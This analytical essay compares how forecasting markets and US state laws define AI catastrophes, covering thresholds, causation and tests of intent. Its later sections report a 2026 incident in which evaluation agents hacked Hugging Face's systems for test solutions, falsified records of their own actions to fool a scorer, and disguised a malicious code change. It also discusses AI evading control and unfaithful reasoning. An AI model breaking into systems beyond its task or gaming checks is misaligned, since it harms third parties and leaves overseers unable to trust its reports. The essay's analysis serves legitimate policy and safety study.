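
Carlini wanted to learn how bad the single worst AI catastrophe of the next few years would be, and a three-day window suits that purpose. It works well for a plane crash or a blackout but badly for a disease. Covid-19 officially killed about seven million people, but its worst three days included only roughly 50,000 reported deaths, less than one percent of the total. Another Manifold question, on whether more than 5% of humanity will die, has a similar problem because it requires the deaths to occur within three months.

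Long windows have the opposite weakness, since any widely used technology will eventually kill a large number of people. Suppose self-driving cars carried all American traffic and were at fault in 4,000 deaths a year, about a tenth of today's road deaths. They would pass the 2035 market's threshold of 1,000 deaths in three months, but would cause only about 33 in a typical three-day period. The market's creator accepted that such a fleet would count even if it was safer than human drivers. None of the five rules subtracts the lives a system saves.

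Writers who limit their definition to a single event don't always apply that limit consistently. The Manifold question on $1 billion of losses or 100 lost lives has such a limit, and its author ruled out adding up the damage from several incidents. Yet the author's list of qualifying events includes a chatbot that persuades 100 people to kill themselves. Those deaths would presumably follow from a hundred separate conversations, perhaps spread over years, with only the chatbot in common.

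Counting losses by their underlying fault seems the best of these rules for AI, even though that fault is hard to diagnose. Thousands of copies of the same model can make the same mistake in different places on different days, and counting each mistake as a separate event would leave out the main way AI accidents could become large.

### Injuries, property and lost business

Deaths are the easiest harm to count, and McDuck's series counts only deaths, so an attack that blinded ten thousand people without killing anyone would not meet any of its thresholds. SB 53 counts serious injuries together with deaths. If the dosing system killed two patients a week and seriously injured ten others, it would pass the threshold of 50 in the fifth week instead of the twenty-sixth. The law does not define "serious injury", so lawyers could dispute whether patients who mostly recovered should count.

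The billion-dollar Manifold question is unusual in adding deaths to financial losses, with each death counted as $10 million. The cyberattack in the previous section, which killed 40 people and destroyed $900 million of property, met neither of California's thresholds, but its losses under this question total $1.3 billion, which meets the question's threshold.

Software faults can cost more than a billion dollars without injuring anyone. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike released a faulty update to Falcon, a program that protects Windows computers from attack. AI had no known part in the fault. About 8.5 million machines crashed and restarted in a loop (Cappelletti, 2024, *CrowdStrike Disruption*), and airlines cancelled thousands of flights. CrowdStrike published a fix within twelve hours, but Delta Air Lines was still cancelling flights five days later.

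The best-known estimate of the cost is $5.4 billion, from Parametrix's *CrowdStrike to Cost Fortune 500 $5.4 billion* (2024). Parametrix, which sells insurance against such outages, released the estimate five days after the event. It covers direct losses to the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, except Microsoft. Healthcare companies lost about $1.9 billion, banks $1.1 billion and six airlines $860 million. As Cappelletti points out, the estimate also leaves out smaller American companies, foreign companies, and businesses that suffered because a supplier was down. The full cost was probably well above $5.4 billion.

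A definition based on insured losses could give a very different result. Parametrix expected insurance to cover only 10% to 20% of its total, or $540 million to $1.08 billion. Fortune (2024) reported estimates of $300 million to $1 billion from the broker Guy Carpenter and $400 million to $1.5 billion from the analytics firm CyberCube. Cappelletti quotes a preliminary estimate from the ratings agency Fitch that put global insured losses in the mid-to-high single-digit billions. The highest of these figures is about thirty times the lowest, so a forecaster asked whether insured losses reached $1 billion could honestly answer yes or no, depending on which firm's estimate they used.

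SB 53 uses a third measure, "damage to, or loss of, property", where property can be tangible or intangible. Most of the CrowdStrike losses were lost revenue and added expense. Lawyers usually distinguish property damage from purely economic loss, and a computer that works normally after a technician restarts it has hardly been damaged. If a frontier model had caused the same outage, a court might therefore put the relevant loss close to zero. A claimant could reply that customers' contracts or inaccessible data are intangible property. The July draft's "damage to rights in money or property", which resembles the wording in the first RAISE Act, would have slightly strengthened the claimant's case.

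Leaving out all lost business excludes most of the harm from the kind of accident that software tends to cause. There is still a reasonable argument for leaving it out, because adding up each company's losses without subtracting offsetting sales overstates the cost to society. A passenger whose flight is cancelled may buy a ticket from another airline, and a shop may sell tomorrow what it could not sell today.

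### Why falls in share prices do not count

Both SB 53 and its New York counterpart exclude losses in the value of equity (shares in companies). A stock market fall in January 2025 illustrates the need for this. DeepSeek, a Chinese startup, had released a chatbot that performed about as well as leading American ones while running on less advanced chips. Investors began to doubt that only companies with enormous budgets could compete, and on 27 January they sold technology shares. The US stock market lost roughly $1 trillion, according to Semafor's *US tech stocks tumble following launch of China’s DeepSeek* (2025). Nvidia, which makes AI chips, lost $589 billion, then a record one-day fall for any company. Reuters' *DeepSeek turns tech, Wall Street upside down* (2025) put Nvidia's loss at $593 billion.

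This was a thousand times California's $1 billion threshold. Shareholders were poorer, but the companies' factories and software worked as before, and customers could expect cheaper AI. Without an exclusion of this kind, a successful product launch might count as a catastrophe. Carlini's question has no explicit exclusion, and its three-day window would not rule out the fall, which took only one day. The fall does not count under that question because the AI was not at fault for the losses.

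The billion-dollar Manifold question excludes a fall in a company's share price after its AI says something embarrassing. It also excludes a temporary crash in which one trader's loss is another's gain, such as the "flash crash" of 2010, when American share prices plunged and recovered within the same afternoon.

California's broader rule probably excludes some losses caused by fraud. Suppose a model ran a fraud that inflated a company's share price, and pension funds lost $3 billion when the price collapsed. A court would probably exclude their loss, although it came from something very close to theft. If the model had stolen the shares from the funds' accounts, the funds would have lost the property itself, and the exclusion should not apply. A narrower exclusion could have covered only price changes in which nobody was deceived or robbed.

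### Five tests of causation

A loss of the right kind still has to come from the AI. Consider one of the overdoses. The system recommends ten times the correct dose, a pharmacist approves it without looking closely, and a nurse has muted the alarm on the pump. Definitions use at least five tests for the AI's part in the death, which run roughly from broadest to narrowest:

- *But-for cause.* The patient would have lived if the AI had not been involved. The system passes, but the pharmacist and nurse are but-for causes too. The billion-dollar Manifold question contains this test and adds that the harm must be a direct consequence of the AI's decisions, actions or output.
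- *Material contribution.* The AI's part was more than trivial. SB 53 uses this wording, and a tenfold error in the dose easily meets it.
- *Caused or materially enabled.* The AI either brought about the harm or did a significant part of making it possible. The first RAISE Act used this phrase. The dosing system passes, whereas a model that made an existing plot slightly deadlier may have contributed to the deaths without enabling them.
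- *Principal cause.* The AI was one of the most important causes. Metaculus's Ragnarök series refers to a catastrophe "resulting principally" from the use of AI. The 2035 market requires AI to be "a primary cause" and allows humans to share responsibility, so the overdose could qualify.
- *Main or legally responsible cause.* The AI was more important than anything else, or was the party at fault. McDuck's series uses the first version and Carlini's question the second. The pharmacist's approval makes both doubtful.

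The first two tests can give different results. If a scheduling program had moved the patient's appointment to a day when the pump's alarm was off, the program would be a but-for cause of the death, but few people would call its contribution material. An AI model can also contribute materially to a crime without being a but-for cause of it, as when the criminal would otherwise have gotten the same help from another model.

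All five tests are easier to apply to an identified victim than to a statistical pattern. Suppose 42 patients a week die in the wards that use the dosing system, where 40 would have died anyway, and the records don't show which two deaths the overdoses caused. The chance that the system caused any one death is about 5%. A family suing over a single death would fail, because it usually has to show that the system more likely than not caused that death. The evidence for about 104 extra deaths over the year could still be strong. The Manifold market on 2035 excludes diffuse effects, such as a recommendation system that worsens mental health in general, unless an investigation ties "a specific, countable death toll" primarily to the AI.

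### What SB 53 leaves out

California narrows its broad test with exclusions. One covers information a model provides if people can already get it "in a substantially similar form" elsewhere. If a model repeats a page from a published chemistry textbook, the developer need not treat the resulting risk as catastrophic. The exclusion probably would not apply if the model gathers scattered facts from fifty papers, corrects the mistakes and answers a user's questions when an attempt fails, because that combined assistance is not public even if each fact is.

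The alternative source must be something other than a foundation model, the law's term for a general-purpose model trained on broad data. Competing companies often release models with similar abilities, so without this limit each company could argue that its model added no risk because a rival's would have given the same answer. The same dangerous information could then fall outside the definition for all of them.

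SB 1047 originally used a related comparison. Its March 2024 version, as described in the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047* (2024), covered abilities that could enable certain harms if those harms would be "significantly more difficult to cause without access to a covered model". An evaluator applying that test has to estimate how far a malicious person would get without a covered model. SB 53's exclusion requires a simpler check of what is already published, but that check provides less information about how much the model helps.

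Another exclusion applies when a model works in combination with other software and "did not materially contribute" to the harm. If criminals lock hospitals' files with an ordinary program and use a frontier model to translate the ransom note into Portuguese, the model contributes little to the damage. This exclusion appears to repeat a requirement in the main definition. In practice, it may reassure developers whose models become small parts of other companies' products.

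### When a person approves the AI's work

Carlini explained his test with the example of a bridge. If an AI designs a bridge, no human reviews the design and the bridge collapses, the deaths count. If an engineer works with an AI that is known to make mistakes, reviews the design and signs it off, the collapse is the engineer's fault. The deaths then don't count, even if the design, the error and the number of victims are the same as in the first case.

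A reader of the billion-dollar Manifold question suggested that the CrowdStrike outage might already qualify if ChatGPT had written the faulty code. The question's author was hesitant to blame the AI fully if a human had reviewed, edited and submitted the code. The author observed that many programmers use software that completes their lines of code, and nobody blames that software for their bugs.

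Holding the reviewer responsible makes sense when they could realistically have found the mistake, but less so as designs become too long or complex for a person to check. If an engineer spends two minutes approving a ten-thousand-page bridge design and the bridge collapses, Carlini would not count the collapse, even though the approval did not make the bridge any safer. If such approvals became common, AI could cause more accidents while fewer met the definition.

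Carlini (2025) found that most survey respondents expected AI to cause more than a few billion dollars of damage, but most also doubted that it would greatly help non-experts do harm. He guessed that they expected experts to do the damage with AI. They may instead have expected accidents, because under his fault test, an expert who deliberately used AI to cause damage would normally be the one at fault, so the damage would not count.

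### The AI-designed pathogen

The main cause is harder to identify when people and AI contribute different things to the same disaster. In the pathogen case that a commenter put to Scrooge McDuck, the AI helps determine how dangerous the strain is, and the laboratory's staff determine whether it gets out. Neither would have killed ten million people alone, so both are but-for causes, and both contributed materially. Applying a test for one main cause would require choosing between them.

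McDuck's three provisional criteria on Manifold compare the laboratory's faults with how much the AI contributed to the strain's deadliness. They include no rule for weighing a very large AI contribution against a very obvious blunder, which is probably the most likely combination.

An AI may also cause only some of an event's deaths. Suppose the laboratory's own strain would have killed three million people, and the AI's changes raised the toll to twelve million. The total passes the ten-million threshold, but the nine million deaths the AI added do not. McDuck's wording seems to count all the deaths if the AI is the main cause and none otherwise, with no way to count only the nine million.

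The answer differs under other definitions. The 2035 market requires the AI to be directly involved in the "operational chain", for example by controlling a vehicle or by giving a decision such as "safe to proceed" that people follow. Design work done months before the escape probably wouldn't qualify. On the Manifold question about 5% of humanity, Eliezer Yudkowsky thought the most likely route to a Yes was someone using an AI short of superintelligence to build a pandemic, but he too wondered whether that would count.

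### When another person does the harm

New York's legislators wrote a separate clause for cases in which someone else uses a model to cause harm. They changed it substantially within a year.

The early print of the RAISE Act set a fairly low bar for causation. Harm by an "intervening human actor" counted against the developer only if the developer's activities made it "substantially easier or more likely". That test would cover an attack by a beginner whom the model had guided through every step, but not one by a skilled attacker who had used the model only to correct his spelling.

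The legislature then passed a stricter version. According to Gluck's *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*, it required that the developer's activities were a substantial factor in the harm, that the other person's conduct was reasonably foreseeable as a "probable consequence" of those activities, and that reasonable measures could have prevented or reduced the harm. Gluck notes that SB 53 has none of these limits.

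"Probable consequence" could have been very hard to prove, depending on whether a court considered the particular attack or attacks in general. Before a company releases a model, it is not probable that a particular man will use it to attack a particular water plant. But if the model has a hundred million users, some of them will almost certainly try to misuse it.

The amended act, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, drops the clause and adopts California's definition, including the material-contribution test and the exclusions. It also preserves a large developer's right to argue that "another person, entity, or factor" may be responsible for a harm. Berman and Oberfield (2025), in *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation*, saw this as an attempt to soften the effect of liability on companies that report incidents. The provision does not specify what a court should do if both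 the developer and the other person are responsible.

### Broad or narrow

The main argument for a broad causal test is that large accidents rarely have one cause. Investigators can nearly always find a tired operator, a missed warning or a manager who cut the budget. If a definition counts only harm for which AI was the main cause, a human mistake may exclude an accident even if a better model would have prevented all the harm. A broad test also suits assessments made before an accident. A developer can examine whether its model would help an attacker, but cannot know how a court would later divide the blame among the attacker, the model and a careless security guard.

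A broad test becomes less informative as more people use AI. If engineers, doctors and criminals all consult AI models every day, a model will have had some part in most disasters, including many that would have happened anyway. The number of "AI catastrophes" could rise because AI had become more common, even if it were no more dangerous. The word "material" is meant to exclude weak cases, but it leaves a court or a market's creator to decide how much help counts. Developers can also fairly object to being held responsible for crimes they didn't intend and couldn't have stopped.

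These objections have less force when the only consequence is a duty to assess and report a risk. New York's changes fit this pattern. When the act banned deploying models that posed an unreasonable risk, it had the strict clause about other people's actions. The amendments removed the ban, left mainly duties to publish and report, and replaced the strict clause with the broad Californian test. A narrow test is more useful for forecasting whether AI itself will go badly wrong, because a Yes should be evidence of how the AI behaves, not just of how widely it is used.

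## Judging whether the AI acted maliciously, recklessly or with poor judgement

Forecasters who want to learn how AI behaves have to specify what counts as bad behaviour by a machine. Some definitions rely on ordinary opinion, some require a malfunction, some compare the AI's conduct with a human crime, and the newest American laws list particular acts. An incident in July 2026 is a good test of all four approaches, because AI models clearly did something wrong and the harm was far too small to raise questions about severity thresholds.

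### The break-in at Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a website where people share AI models and datasets. On 16 July it announced that an intruder had spent a weekend inside part of its systems. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) described the intrusion as "driven, end to end, by an autonomous AI agent system". The company had reported the intrusion to law enforcement and did not know at the time whose model was responsible.

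Five days later OpenAI announced that the models were its own. In *OpenAI and Hugging Face partner to address security incident during model evaluation*, OpenAI (2026) said it had been testing GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model on ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises. The evaluation prompted the models to find and exploit weaknesses in software, and OpenAI had made them less likely to refuse such work in order to measure the most they could do. The models inferred that Hugging Face might hold solutions to the exercises, broke into its systems and took test solutions from a database. OpenAI described them as "hyperfocused on finding a solution" and willing to go to extreme lengths for a narrow goal.

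Hugging Face found unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and to several credentials. It found no evidence of tampering with its public models and datasets, but was still checking whether the intrusion had affected partner or customer data. It rebuilt the compromised machines and replaced the credentials. OpenAI later said that the models had also used four accounts on other services. In their statements, neither company mentioned an injury or gave a figure for the cost.

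In August, an outside team published a fuller account of the models' behaviour, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, a safety research group. They studied about 1,300 transcripts, each the record of one agent, meaning a single run of a model. They estimated that about 700 agents joined the attack and that roughly 95% of these were runs of the unreleased model. Each agent had instructions to exploit its target through one specified weakness. Perhaps a third of the exercises were impossible to solve that way, and agents with impossible exercises looked for another way to pass.

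### What most smart people would say

Scrooge McDuck's series on Manifold counts a disaster if most smart people would say the AI's act was "malicious, reckless, or poor judgement". Press descriptions of the July incident show how much such opinions can differ. Claims Journal's *OpenAI Models Hacked Another Company's Systems by Mistake* (2026) reported that the models had "inadvertently" hacked Hugging Face, while Fatimah's *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup* (2026) used "rogue", which suggests rebellion. OpenAI's own post uses neither "inadvertently" nor "rogue".

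Part of the disagreement is about whether to judge the company or its models. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* quotes Clement Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, as believing that "there was no malicious intent" on OpenAI's part. That could be true of the company even if its models acted maliciously. Similarly, "inadvertently" is a fair description of OpenAI's role, but not of what the agents did, because hundreds of them spent days getting into somebody else's servers.

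McDuck's question can be answered without settling this, because it requires only poor judgement, the weakest of the three descriptions. Few people would defend breaking into another company's computers to pass a test as good judgement. The incident therefore meets the conduct clause, unless OpenAI's prompts amounted to an authorised order to break in.

Poor judgement, like negligence, includes cases in which the AI never noticed the risk, so it covers much more than recklessness. An AI system that controls a dam's gates is reckless, in the ordinary sense, if it calculates that opening them all will flood a campsite and does so anyway to protect a turbine. If it opens them without checking whether anyone is camping downstream, it has at most shown poor judgement. AI systems probably make the second kind of error more often, since a risk missing from their training data may not affect their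 decisions. A definition limited to recklessness would exclude many of these accidents.

"Poor judgement" can also cover decisions that aren't negligent. Suppose the system relies on one of two respectable weather forecasts, as a competent engineer might have done, and opens the gates six hours too late. A court might find no fault, but some people would still call the decision poor judgement.

How many people would call the late release poor judgement probably depends on the number of deaths. People judge the same decision more harshly when it turns out badly, a tendency psychologists call outcome bias. Most people might accept the late release as a reasonable call if it soaked a few tents, but probably not if it killed ten thousand people. The conduct clause may therefore exclude very little on the higher rungs of McDuck's ladder. It would still exclude cases where an AI deliberately chose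 the lesser of two disasters, such as by flooding a village to save a city.

### Behaviour that nobody expected

Metaculus' *Before 2032, will we see an event precipitated by AI malfunction* covers events that "involve an AI system behaving unexpectedly", according to *Probability of AI caused disaster*, a post comparing forecasting questions. Its criteria don't use words like "reckless". They exclude disasters that were ordered by a human or caused by human negligence, such as a failure to monitor the AI properly. The rogue-AI question on Manifold similarly requires actions that were "unexpected and not reasonably predictable by its operators".

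Neither question requires the AI to have a mental state, so both a car that accelerates because of a software bug and a model that schemes against its owners can qualify. This makes the test easier to apply to simple systems, for which "judgement" may be the wrong word.

The post treats McDuck's test as similar to Metaculus's malfunction test, and the two would often give the same answer. But McDuck's test concerns the quality of the AI's decision, whereas the malfunction test concerns how far the decision departs from what the operators expected. If a patient dies because a hospital's triage system underrates chest pain in women, and the managers already knew about this flaw, the system's decision was bad but not unexpected. Conversely, if the dam system floods the village to save the city and its operators had no idea it could make such a choice, its decision is unexpected but arguably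 correct.

A test based on surprise also becomes harder to meet as AI systems misbehave more often. Before July 2026, few people outside the field would have predicted that a model would break into another company to pass an exam. A laboratory can reasonably predict it now. If a similar break-in killed a million people in 2030, someone could argue that the rogue-AI question excludes it because the earlier case had made it predictable. Comparing the AI's behaviour with its instructions and published intended uses would be safer, since neither changes when people come to expect misbehaviour.

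In the July incident, OpenAI expected its models to attack software, since that was the exercise, but it did not expect them to attack Hugging Face. The attack on Hugging Face caused the harm, so the incident counts as unexpected. Metaculus's exclusion for human negligence is a bigger obstacle to counting the incident. OpenAI had paused several evaluations a few days earlier because agents had misused an internal system, so a forecaster would have to decide whether its staff should have foreseen the attack. That decision could change how the question resolves, even though the agents' conduct would be the same.

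### If a human had done the same thing

SB 1047, the RAISE Act as first passed and SB 3444 all use a test based on whether the AI's conduct would be a crime if a human did it. Under the New York State Senate's version of the RAISE Act, the model must act with "no meaningful human intervention", and its conduct, if a human did it, must be a crime "that requires intent, recklessness, or gross negligence" under the state's penal law. Soliciting or aiding such a crime also counts.

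The other two bills change some of the conditions. SB 1047 also covered models that acted with "limited" human oversight, but it required the conduct to result in death, great bodily injury, or damage to or loss of property. The Illinois bill replaces "gross negligence" with "negligence". This may not be a large extension, because the negligence must still be enough for a criminal offence. Illinois's criminal code defines negligence as a "substantial deviation" from reasonable care, and ordinary carelessness is usually a matter for a civil suit. All three tests therefore require much more than "poor judgement".

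They also exclude strict-liability crimes, such as many traffic and food-safety offences. If an AI-run factory shipped contaminated food despite taking every reasonable precaution, the company might have committed an offence, but the AI's conduct would not meet the test.

Deciding what to assume about the imaginary human is harder. If a hospital system recommends ten times the correct dose of a drug, the imaginary human is a doctor who prescribed that dose. The same prescription might come from a doctor who meant to kill the patient, one who was grossly careless, or one who made an understandable slip that is no crime. A court must therefore attribute a state of mind to the doctor, and the obvious place to look for one is in the machine's own reasons. The human-equivalent wording solves the problem that an AI is not a legal person, but it doesn't settle what the AI was trying to do.

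A break-in is an easier case because people rarely commit one by accident. In New York, a person commits computer trespass by knowingly using a computer without authorisation and thereby knowingly accessing certain material on it. A human who did what the agents did at Hugging Face would very likely be guilty. The RAISE Act does not list "knowingly" among its three mental states, but a court would probably count it, since it would be strange for a law to cover reckless crimes but not knowing ones.

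The result under SB 1047 is less certain. The agents copied material that Hugging Face still has, so this may not count as a loss of property, although the cost of rebuilding machines might count as damage. SB 1047's separate provision for cyberattacks covered only attacks on critical infrastructure, which probably doesn't include a site for sharing AI models.

### New York's change to a list of acts

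The amendments that Governor Hochul signed in March 2026 repealed the RAISE Act's original article and put a new one in its place. The new text, which the New York State Senate printed as S. 8828, uses California's list of acts instead of the broad crime test:

| What the model does | Human involvement | Mental state required |
|---|---|---|
| Gives expert-level assistance in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon | Any amount | None |
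| Carries out a cyberattack | No meaningful oversight, intervention or supervision | None stated |
| Does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it | No meaningful oversight, intervention or supervision | Whatever the crime requires, usually intent |
| Evades the control of its developer or user | Any amount | None stated |

The comparison with a human applies only to the four named crimes. The act treats a cyberattack as a separate alternative, so nobody has to consider a human attacker's state of mind. The meaning of "cyberattack" may be disputed, however, because the act defines sixteen terms but not that one. "Evading" is also slightly ambiguous because it usually implies intent. If a model keeps running because a shutdown command never reached it, a court could decide either way on whether that counts as evading.

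The FRONTIER Act's list is nearly the same. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* from the office of Rep. Trahan, one of the bill's two sponsors, the list also covers help with cyber weapons. The Act drops the requirement that the help be "expert-level" and instead requires that it not be publicly available elsewhere.

The change narrowed New York's definition in some places and widened it in others. It narrowed most for reckless killings, because the new list leaves out manslaughter, which the original act would have covered. In the earlier example, an agent at a chemical plant silences a pressure alarm, after which a tank bursts and kills 120 people. A human who did that might be guilty of manslaughter. New York treats a reckless killing as murder only if it shows "depraved indifference to human life".

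The law may treat injuries differently from deaths. New York's penal law counts recklessly injuring someone as the lowest degree of assault, while California's defines assault as an attempt to injure. If the burst tank seriously injured sixty workers and killed nobody, New York's definition might cover the accident and California's might not, even though the two statutes use the same word and New York's legislators meant them to match.

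The new list also leaves out arson, kidnapping and sabotage, but it covers a model that escapes control, even if no human could commit a comparable crime. Someone mainly worried about AI systems turning against their developers might well prefer it, while the old list should appeal more to someone worried about careless automation.

New York also dropped a broad category of reportable incident. The original act covered a frontier model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a ..." if this showed an increased risk of critical harm, whatever the model's state of mind. The categories that replaced this one cover a loss of control that injures or kills someone, and certain kinds of deception.

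A list of named acts has practical advantages. A developer can test whether its model will carry out a cyberattack or resist being shut down, but can hardly test it against the whole penal law. The list also partly addresses Hochul's complaint that the original bill was not specific enough.

The July incident easily fits the new list. The agents carried out a cyberattack in any ordinary sense, and they left the environment OpenAI meant to keep them in. OpenAI could argue that its staff were supervising an evaluation, but the attack went on for days, so that supervision was hardly meaningful. The provision on evading control would apply anyway, because it doesn't depend on the level of supervision. It is less clear that the agents committed theft, since Hugging Face still had everything they copied.

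It is less clear whether the reporting rule on deception applies. The rule exempts tests designed to provoke deception, but ExploitGym tests hacking, so the exemption probably doesn't cover it. Many agents tried to falsify the records of their own actions. But in the cases Wijk and colleagues saw, the agents' stated aim was to fool the automated program they thought would score them, not people. Whether that counts as deceiving OpenAI is debatable.

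The differences between the tests are clearer if the harm stays constant and the conduct varies. In each row below, a frontier model runs the chemical plant without human involvement, and 120 people die:

| What the agent did | Ordinary opinion | Malfunction | Crime test in the original RAISE Act | Newer list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burst the tank on purpose to stop staff from switching it off | Counts | Counts, unless the operators expected it | Counts, as murder | Counts, as murder and evading control |
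| Silenced an alarm it had identified as a warning | Counts | Probably counts | Counts, as manslaughter | Doubtful |
| Never checked whether the valve fed a second tank | Counts | Might count | Counts only if grossly negligent | Does not count |
| Made the right decision on a false sensor reading | Does not count | Might count | Does not count | Does not count |

The second and third rows are probably the most likely kinds of accident, and the newer list handles them worst.

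### When an outcome counts as intended

Murder, extortion and theft usually require intent, and people disagree about whether a machine can have any. Some computer scientists have tried to define intention by what an agent would choose, without reference to consciousness. *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018) describes an agent by the probabilities it assigns to the effects of its actions and the value it places on the results, and assumes that it chooses the action with the highest expected value. Roughly, the agent intends an outcome if it would not have taken the action had the action made no difference to that outcome.

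The trolley case from philosophy illustrates the problem. A runaway trolley is heading towards five people, and an agent can divert it to a side track where it will kill one man. If he weren't there, the agent would still pull the lever, so his death is a side effect. In another version, the side track loops back towards the five, and the trolley stops only because it hits the man. Without him there would be no point in pulling the lever, so hitting him is part of the plan. People typically judge pulling the lever to be less permissible in the second version, although the number of deaths is the same.

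*The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024), by Francis Rhys Ward and colleagues, gives a related definition of intent for machine-learning systems. Under this definition, an agent intends an outcome if guaranteeing that outcome in advance would make some other course of action at least as good as the one it chose.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent values the answers to a test at 10. Breaking into a company that has them is certain to succeed but takes effort, which the agent counts as a loss of 1, so breaking in is worth 9. Honest work involves no loss but has only a 30% chance of producing the answers, so it is worth 3, and the agent breaks in.

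Now suppose someone promises to give the agent the answers whatever it does. The break-in is still worth 9, because the agent would have the answers but would have wasted the effort of breaking in. Honest work is now worth 10, so the agent no longer has a reason to break in. Because guaranteeing the answers removes that reason, getting them was what the agent intended.

The break-in also damages the company, which doesn't matter to the agent either way. Suppose another intruder would have caused the same damage anyway. The break-in is still worth 9 to the agent and honest work 3, so its choice doesn't change. The damage was therefore a side effect that the agent did not intend. We still have to decide whether the agent was reckless about the damage, or caused it knowingly because it was practically certain to occur.

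The agent intended to gain access to the company's computers as a means of getting the answers, since it could have got them without breaking in if the company had given it a password. Many computer crimes consist of unauthorised access, whether or not any damage follows, so an agent can intend the crime without intending the harm.

The simple test fails when an agent has more than one motive. Suppose the break-in also yields credentials that the agent values at 5, which brings the break-in's total value to 14. Honest work is worth 10 if someone guarantees only the answers and 8 if someone guarantees only the credentials, so the agent breaks in either way. The test seems to show that it intended neither outcome, which is absurd. If someone guarantees both, honest work is worth 15 and the agent no longer has a reason to break in. A workable definition therefore has to identify the smallest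 group of outcomes that together explain the choice.

Many agents in the July attack had mixed motives. Wijk and colleagues used AI software to classify why 100 agents joined during the busiest hour for recruitment. Ninety-seven showed interest in the scoring program, 89 in solutions or records of other attempts, 66 in credentials or shared infrastructure, and 21 in helping other agents. The scoring program was the main motive for about 60%, and solutions or records for about 30%. OpenAI's first account, that the models were after solutions, was therefore incomplete. Many agents already believed that their exercise had no solution and wanted to learn how to trick the scorer.

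In principle, investigators could test an AI's intentions more directly than a person's. They could rerun the same model, give it the scoring program at the start and see whether it still attacked Hugging Face. Ward and colleagues showed that their definition could be used to infer a language model's intentions from its behaviour. But OpenAI deactivated the unreleased model after the incident, and Wijk and colleagues could not query it. OpenAI told them that its own researchers couldn't either.

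### Blame for side effects

For harm that the agent did not intend, Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner offer a measure of blame between 0 and 1. It starts with how much more likely the action made the harm, compared with an alternative. They then reduce this figure if the alternative would have cost the agent more:

blame = (increase in probability) × (N − extra cost of the alternative) ÷ N

The person making the judgement chooses N, which must be larger than the cost of any available action. A larger N makes cost less of an excuse. If several alternatives were available, the one that gives the highest blame determines the result.

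Suppose the break-in had a 90% chance of damaging the company and honest work had none. Honest work took less effort than the break-in, so there is no reduction, and the agent's blame for the damage is 0.9. If honest work had taken 4 more units of effort than the break-in, the blame would fall to 0.54 with an N of 10, but only to about 0.86 with an N of 100. The reduction accounts for how much the alternative would have demanded of the agent. In an extreme case, if Bob could have saved Tom only by giving up his own life, we don't usually blame Bob for Tom's death.

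This measure resembles recklessness more than negligence, because it uses the agent's own probabilities from before it acted. An agent that thought harm was impossible gets no blame, provided its belief was reasonable. To cover an agent that should have seen the danger, a judge would have to use the probabilities a reasonable agent would have assigned. The formula also can't settle how much an AI's effort or lost reward should excuse, since someone has to choose N and decide which burdens to include.

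### Risky agents without intentions

In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents without Intentions* (2024), the law professors Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin propose judging AI systems by objective standards, such as whether their conduct was reasonable, rather than by their intentions. They would hold the people who design and use these systems responsible for the risks. They argue that current AI systems don't have intentions in the way humans do, so if liability depended on intention, people could escape it by having a program do the work. In their view, an employer that replaces an employee with software shouldn't owe others less care as a result.

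On this view, the provisions on cyberattacks and evading control are the best parts of the newer laws because they describe what the AI does without referring to its mental state. Murder and theft are poor criteria, since a court might find that a machine had killed fifty-one people but could not have murdered them. "Poor judgement" works quite well if it means a decision a competent person would not have made.

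One reply is that the law already attributes intent to companies, which have no inner life, and could treat an AI's pattern of choices in a similar way. The formal definitions of intent show that this need not be arbitrary. Distinguishing an AI's goals from side effects also helps predict what it will do next. An agent that wanted to damage Hugging Face would have looked for another way in after losing access, while one that wanted details of the scorer would have lost interest once it concluded that Hugging Face didn't have them. Wijk and colleagues describe a similar case, in which one influential agent hoped that Hugging Face's systems might be involved in running the programs that the exercises told agents to attack. It seemed to lose interest after the agents it had assigned to check found no evidence of a connection, although its transcript ends soon afterwards.

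Whether this reply succeeds depends on what the definition is for. Ayres and Balkin are mainly concerned with who should pay for harm, and a victim's losses are the same whatever the AI was trying to achieve, so a statute that assigns liability probably doesn't have to refer to the AI's intentions. But forecasters who want to know whether AI systems are pursuing goals against human wishes need at least a crude account of those intentions.

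### Reading a model's reasons

Recklessness requires awareness of a risk. Many current models write out their reasoning before they act, which gives investigators evidence of awareness that they seldom have about people. In July, one agent wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another acknowledged that attacking outside systems was beyond the intended scope, then decided to continue because its task was impossible and its peers were doing it. Similar statements from a person would be close to a confession. Wijk and colleagues found no case in which an agent concluded that hacking Hugging Face was part of its intended task.

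A few agents held back. One called the activity malicious and declined to take part. Another avoided deleting or restarting Hugging Face's machines, though it kept using credentials it had no right to use. A third considered emailing the owner of a private dataset but dropped the idea after another agent objected that this would be manipulation. A search of all the transcripts found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, but none did. These exceptions make it harder to argue that the models could not tell acceptable conduct from harmful conduct. It seems fair to call the attack reckless in the ordinary sense, if the written reasoning reflects what drove the agents.

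An AI's written reasoning is uncertain evidence of what it took into account when it acted. Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) by adding hints to questions and checking whether models' written reasoning disclosed them. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet relied on a hint, its reasoning mentioned the hint only about a quarter of the time. An agent that writes nothing about a risk may therefore still have taken it into account. A written statement that an attack is out of bounds is better evidence, because it shows that the agent at least had that information available when it acted.

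The July evidence also has limits. Wijk and colleagues had too much text to read, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, to analyse it. They warned that its analysis often adopted the point of view of the agent under review. In one case, the analysis did not make clear that an agent had disguised a malicious change to Hugging Face's code as routine diagnostics. They also checked only 10 to 30 transcripts to see whether agents understood that their behaviour was unintended.

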